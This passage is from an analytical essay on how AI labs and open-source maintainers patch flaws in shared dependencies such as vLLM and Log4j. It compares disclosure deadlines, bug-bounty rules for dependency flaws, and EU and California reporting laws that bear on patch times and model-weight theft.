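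Review is already becoming a constraint. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that reviewers often need to understand a complex flaw well enough to have written the patch themselves. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that coding tools are creating more review work for maintainers, many of whom lack reliable funding. Google's *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) acknowledges that finding more flaws adds to maintainers' work, and presents automated patches as a way to reduce it. *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (OpenSSF, 2026) says that AI coding tools also increase the work of keeping components up to date. If upstream maintainers fall behind, labs may wait longer for official fixes even if their own agents are fast.

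Testing and deployment also limit how much time agents can save. Suppose a lab needs eight hours to adapt a fix to its fork, 12 to build and test the new image, and five to roll it out. An agent that adapts the fix in one hour cuts the total from 25 hours to 18, and 17 of those are spent on building, testing and rollout. Agents could shorten testing as well, by writing missing tests or comparing thousands of outputs, but the lab would still have to decide how long to watch the first servers before updating the rest.

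## Incentives and disclosure rules for labs and open-source projects

How long a lab tests and monitors a patch depends partly on what it would lose if an attacker got in first, and on whether outsiders would find out. Volunteers who maintain a library and developers whose employers pay them to work on open-source software face different pressures than labs do.

| | Volunteer maintainers | Paid open-source maintainers | Frontier labs |
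|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for delay | Mostly the library's users | Users, and employers that sell products built on the project | The lab and its customers, and the public if someone misuses stolen models |
| Who can order a stop | Nobody | Each employer, for its own staff | Management |
| Who sees the work | Anyone | Anyone, except for work on private products | Staff, and sometimes auditors or regulators |
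| What competition rewards | Little, apart from reputation | Speed, features and support for new models | New models, low prices and reliable service |

The entries on competition are inferences from how each group earns money or reputation.

### Maintainers

Log4j's volunteers worked through the weekend after disclosure, although no manager told them to and they would have lost no revenue by waiting. An unpaid team can evidently respond to one famous flaw as fast as a company, but a steady flow of less famous ones is harder to handle. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws that it had found in 680 open-source projects with its own models, and it knew of patches for 629 of the flaws (12%). Maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic, and some reports may have been too recent for anyone to act on. Still, an average of more than seven reports per project is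 a lot for a volunteer with another job.

Maintainers also have to read reports that turn out to be wrong. The data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding flaws, because its security team could not keep up with worthless AI-written reports, according to *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026). Google's open-source bounty programme stopped accepting reports of product flaws on 1 October 2026. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google pays staff to read these reports, so paying maintainers does not solve the problem by itself.

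Google still pays $100 to $15,000 for security patches that have stayed in the project for a month. Paying for patches seems a better incentive than paying for reports, because maintainers need finished fixes more than they need reports. Google, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI have also provided $12.5 million to help maintainers sort through the large number of AI-generated reports, according to daily.dev's summary of an InfoWorld story.

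An employer can assign its own developers to fix a flaw, as Mozilla did in 2026, but it cannot assign the other contributors to a shared project such as vLLM. An employer that sells a product built on the project has a commercial reason to keep the project secure, but it may also want its developers to add features its customers request.

### Why a lab might patch quickly, or not

A lab has more to protect than most open-source projects, because someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. Google's bounty programme for AI products covers attacks that extract a model's parameters, according to SecurityWeek.

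A rough calculation suggests that the threat of theft alone should persuade a lab to accept a short interruption. Suppose stolen weights would cost the lab $64 million, the price of the 54-day training run used as an example earlier, and that stopping the run to install a patch costs $22,800. The patch is worth installing if it lowers the chance of theft by more than

22,800 ÷ 64,000,000 = 0.036%

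If the theft would also do $64 million of harm to other people, the patch is worthwhile for society at a risk of 0.018%, half the risk at which it is worthwhile for the lab alone. A lab that considers only its own losses would therefore wait in some cases where the public would want it to patch. The range of such cases is narrow when interruptions are this cheap, but wider when a patch could make a product unreliable for weeks.

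Labs also have security staff and managers who can stop work. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some model testing in 2026 after a series of cyber incidents and had resumed it under new rules by 1 September. The pause shows that a lab's management can halt a whole line of work, which nobody could do at Log4j, although the incidents did not involve a flawed dependency.

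Anthropic has also said it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This suggests a large effort, but the article does not give the severity of the issues or how long they had been open. A company could fix 18,000 minor issues quickly and leave a serious one unfixed for months.

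Competition is the main reason to expect delays in patching. Labs race to release models, and the engineers who know an inference engine well enough to patch it are probably the ones who prepare it for the next launch. This is an inference. None of the incident accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral describes a patch that waited for a launch, though a lab would have little reason to disclose such a delay.

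Financial markets could strengthen or weaken a lab's incentives to patch and disclose flaws. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026). Shareholders could now lose a great deal within hours of a serious breach, which gives the company a reason to patch quickly. The same risk gives it a reason to say as little as possible about near misses, and investors may notice a late product sooner than a late patch.

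### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it. The two sides agree on a deadline, the developer prepares a fix, and they publish an advisory so that users can upgrade. The deadline is a compromise between publishing immediately, which would help attackers, and promising to stay silent forever, which would give a slow developer no reason to hurry.

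For years, 90 days was a common disclosure deadline, but AI is shortening it. For flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027, Anthropic will set a deadline of 30 days if they are high-severity or critical and 45 days otherwise. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, will adopt a 60-day deadline in February 2027 and a 30-day deadline in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

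Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer does not reply to a report of a critical flaw within 15 days. It normally publishes after 30 days, but may allow 14 more if the maintainer is making progress. If the maintainer releases a patch on day 20, Anthropic can announce the flaw then, but it generally waits until day 50 to publish the full technical details. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days, which Anthropic may extend by another seven.

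Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Withholding details for 90 days protects users only if the flaw stays secret that long. Models can also help write the fix. Anthropic acknowledges that shorter disclosure deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to send patches where possible and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports.

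Maintainers may not be able to meet the new limits. Some of Anthropic's reports of high-severity and critical flaws are already more than 90 days old and past its current deadline, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days before it publishes. Publishing on time would have put users at risk, but extending the deadline gives maintainers less reason to believe that Anthropic will enforce the next one.

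The 30-day wait after a patch is also shorter than the 88-day median delay that Hasan and colleagues found in Java projects. At that pace, most projects would still be running the flawed version when the full details came out. The wait may not protect them much anyway, since attackers can study the patch.

Private reporting fails if the report never reaches the maintainer. Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model for security work, at first required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting them share findings with open-source maintainers, regulators and the public, according to Quartz (2026). The change matters most for dependencies, because a partner that finds a flaw in a shared library can protect its own systems, but the library's other users stay exposed unless it shares the finding.

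Publicity may speed up fixes, but this is hard to show. The security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews reports that all five flaws the company had publicly identified had fixes, while many of those it had reported privately did not. Publicity might have made developers act, but researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish, which would produce the same pattern.

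### Libraries and hosted services

The last step of coordinated disclosure is essential for a library such as Log4j, because its developers cannot upgrade users' copies themselves.

A company that runs a hosted service, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can patch its own servers without asking customers to do anything. If it doesn't disclose the flaw, attackers get no hint and customers are safe as soon as the rollout ends. But customers then cannot tell how long they were exposed, so they cannot distinguish a company that took three hours to patch from one that took three months.

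Under its policy on CVE numbers, OpenAI (2025) generally assigns a number to a flaw in software it distributes, including one that users must act to fix, but generally does not reserve numbers for problems on its own servers. The policy covers only important, exploitable flaws that come to light outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes.

A flaw in Codex, which developers install on their own machines, could therefore get a public CVE entry from OpenAI, while a similar flaw on the servers behind ChatGPT usually would not. When the flaw is in a dependency such as vLLM, the upstream project publishes the entry, which does not record when any lab installed the fix. Outsiders can't use even complete CVE records to compare labs' patch times.

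### Dependencies in the labs' disclosure policies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems, but only Google has published detailed rules for flaws that come from a dependency.

| Company | Flaws in dependencies | Promise about fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No general rule, but excludes recent public zero-days and "dependency hijacking" | Acts "promptly", as far as feasible |
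| Google | In scope for its open-source projects, 30 days after the upstream fix, though reports of product flaws are now on hold | "A sensible timeframe" |
| OpenAI | No general rule for incoming reports, but has a policy for reporting flaws upstream | "In a timely manner" |

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers internet-facing systems that the company owns or controls. It excludes systems run by suppliers, even those on an Anthropic web address. Subject to its discretion, Anthropic also excludes dependency hijacking and widely publicised zero-days that have no patch or have had one for less than 30 days. Dependency hijacking usually means getting a company's software to download an attacker's package in place of the intended one. A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known before the software's developers have fixed it.

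Under these rules, someone who found a vulnerable copy of Log4j on an Anthropic server in December 2021 could have fallen outside the policy until 9 January. Such an exclusion is reasonable because, in the first days after a famous disclosure, a security team already knows about the flaw and would otherwise have to read hundreds of reports repeating it. But the team may have missed a copy, as many did with Log4j, and an outsider who reports it can save them a search when attacks are most likely.

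The reward rules for Anthropic's bug bounty, dated May 2026, contain the same 30-day exclusion. Under the same rules, Anthropic judges reports of public zero-days case by case if a patch has been out for less than seven days. Because the two rules overlap, a researcher who finds an unpatched server on day three cannot be sure of a reward. If another company fixes a flaw after Anthropic passes on the report, Anthropic usually pays $100, also at its discretion. That gives researchers little reason to look for flaws in the third-party software Anthropic uses.

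Google's open-source programme covers third-party dependencies. A researcher must show that the flaw affects a Google project, report it to the dependency's owner first, and wait at least 30 days after the upstream fix before telling Google. This gives the upstream developers the first chance to act and gives Google a month to upgrade without prompting, but it also makes the programme of little use as an early warning.

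It is unclear how much of this survives the pause of October 2026. Rudra reports that Google still accepts supply-chain reports, which concern weaknesses in how it builds and publishes software, such as leaked passwords for uploading packages. An accidental flaw in a library is more like the product flaws that Google has stopped accepting, so the pause probably covers most dependency flaws. Google plans an update in early 2027. It sends reports about its AI and Cloud products to separate programmes.

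For hosted services, including those on deepmind.com, an older copy of Google's rules requires researchers who report outdated software to confirm that the old version has a notable flaw and explain why it poses a risk where Google uses it. This filters out reports that only repeat a version number. It also matches good practice inside a company, where a team should check whether it uses the flawed part of a library.

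OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* directs researchers to its bug bounty and does not mention dependencies. When the bounty began, TechTarget reported that it excluded flaws involving dormant open-source projects, which could mean abandoned dependencies or OpenAI's own old code. In a 2024 copy of the terms, OpenAI asks researchers to keep flaws confidential until it authorizes their release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving a report. This target does not commit OpenAI to fixing the flaw by then.

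OpenAI is more specific about flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws in open-source and commercial products, including those OpenAI discovers by using the products in its own operations. A lab that finds a flaw this way can protect itself first and then help other users, as OpenAI did when it wrote the fix for redis-py.

None of these policies sets a maximum time for patching a critical flaw. The contrast is sharpest at Anthropic, which will soon give volunteer maintainers 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw, but sets itself no deadline for fixing one. The two situations differ, because the 30 days limit how long Anthropic stays silent and do not oblige anyone to finish a patch. Attackers could also learn from a fixed public limit how long a flaw is likely to stay open, and engineers might skip tests to meet it. But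 Anthropic's policy for others allows extensions and exceptions in hard cases, and a lab could include the same allowances in a target for its own systems.

### What the law requires labs to report

The laws that apply to labs mostly require them to report incidents, and these reports reveal little about ordinary patching. The main laws are the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta declined.

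| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers a report | Deadline | Patch times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | A flaw in the product that attackers are using, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for details | Authorities can partly work them out, for exploited flaws only |
| EU code of practice, security chapter | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | A serious incident, including theft of weights | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 to 15 days for other kinds of harm | Incidents only |
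| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Incidents only |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to recording patch times. After the first two notices about an exploited flaw, a manufacturer has to send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. Authorities could compare the dates in the notices and the report to see how long the fix took, but these documents go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and are not normally public. The duty doesn't cover flaws that a lab patches before anyone exploits them, so even the authorities would learn only about the worst cases.

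The Act also distinguishes between libraries and services. It covers software that people install, such as a desktop app or a coding tool, along with any remote processing the product needs to work. The servers behind an AI company's desktop app would probably count, though that is an inference from the definition. The Act generally does not cover a service that people use only through a website. Volunteers who do not sell their software have no such duties, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter ones.

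From December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to fix flaws "without delay", again without specifying a number of days. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component, including an open-source one, will have to tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written. The rule will make what OpenAI did for redis-py a legal duty. It could ease the burden on volunteers if companies send good patches with their reports.

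SB 53 has a much higher threshold for reporting than the EU code. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an attacker used an unpatched inference engine to copy a model and nobody was hurt, that part of the law would not require a report. The EU code would require one within five days, because it classes the theft of weights as a serious breach in itself.

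The frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish may also reveal more about patching. They must describe, among other things, how developers protect unreleased model weights, and developers face penalties for failing to follow them. A patch deadline in a lab's framework would therefore be enforceable, which gives cautious labs a reason to leave it out.

Outside audits could test patching without making it public. An auditor with access to deployment records could measure the time from an upstream release to the last updated server. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are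 voluntary, and it is not yet clear whether the standards will mention patching.

A patching standard would also have to name the attacker it is meant to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers a lab should be able to resist, from amateurs to the most capable states. This suggests setting patch deadlines by how quickly each kind of attacker can turn a published fix into a working attack. A week might often be enough against amateurs. The most capable states may know about a flaw before its disclosure. No patch deadline would be short enough against them, so a lab also has to rely on isolation and monitoring.
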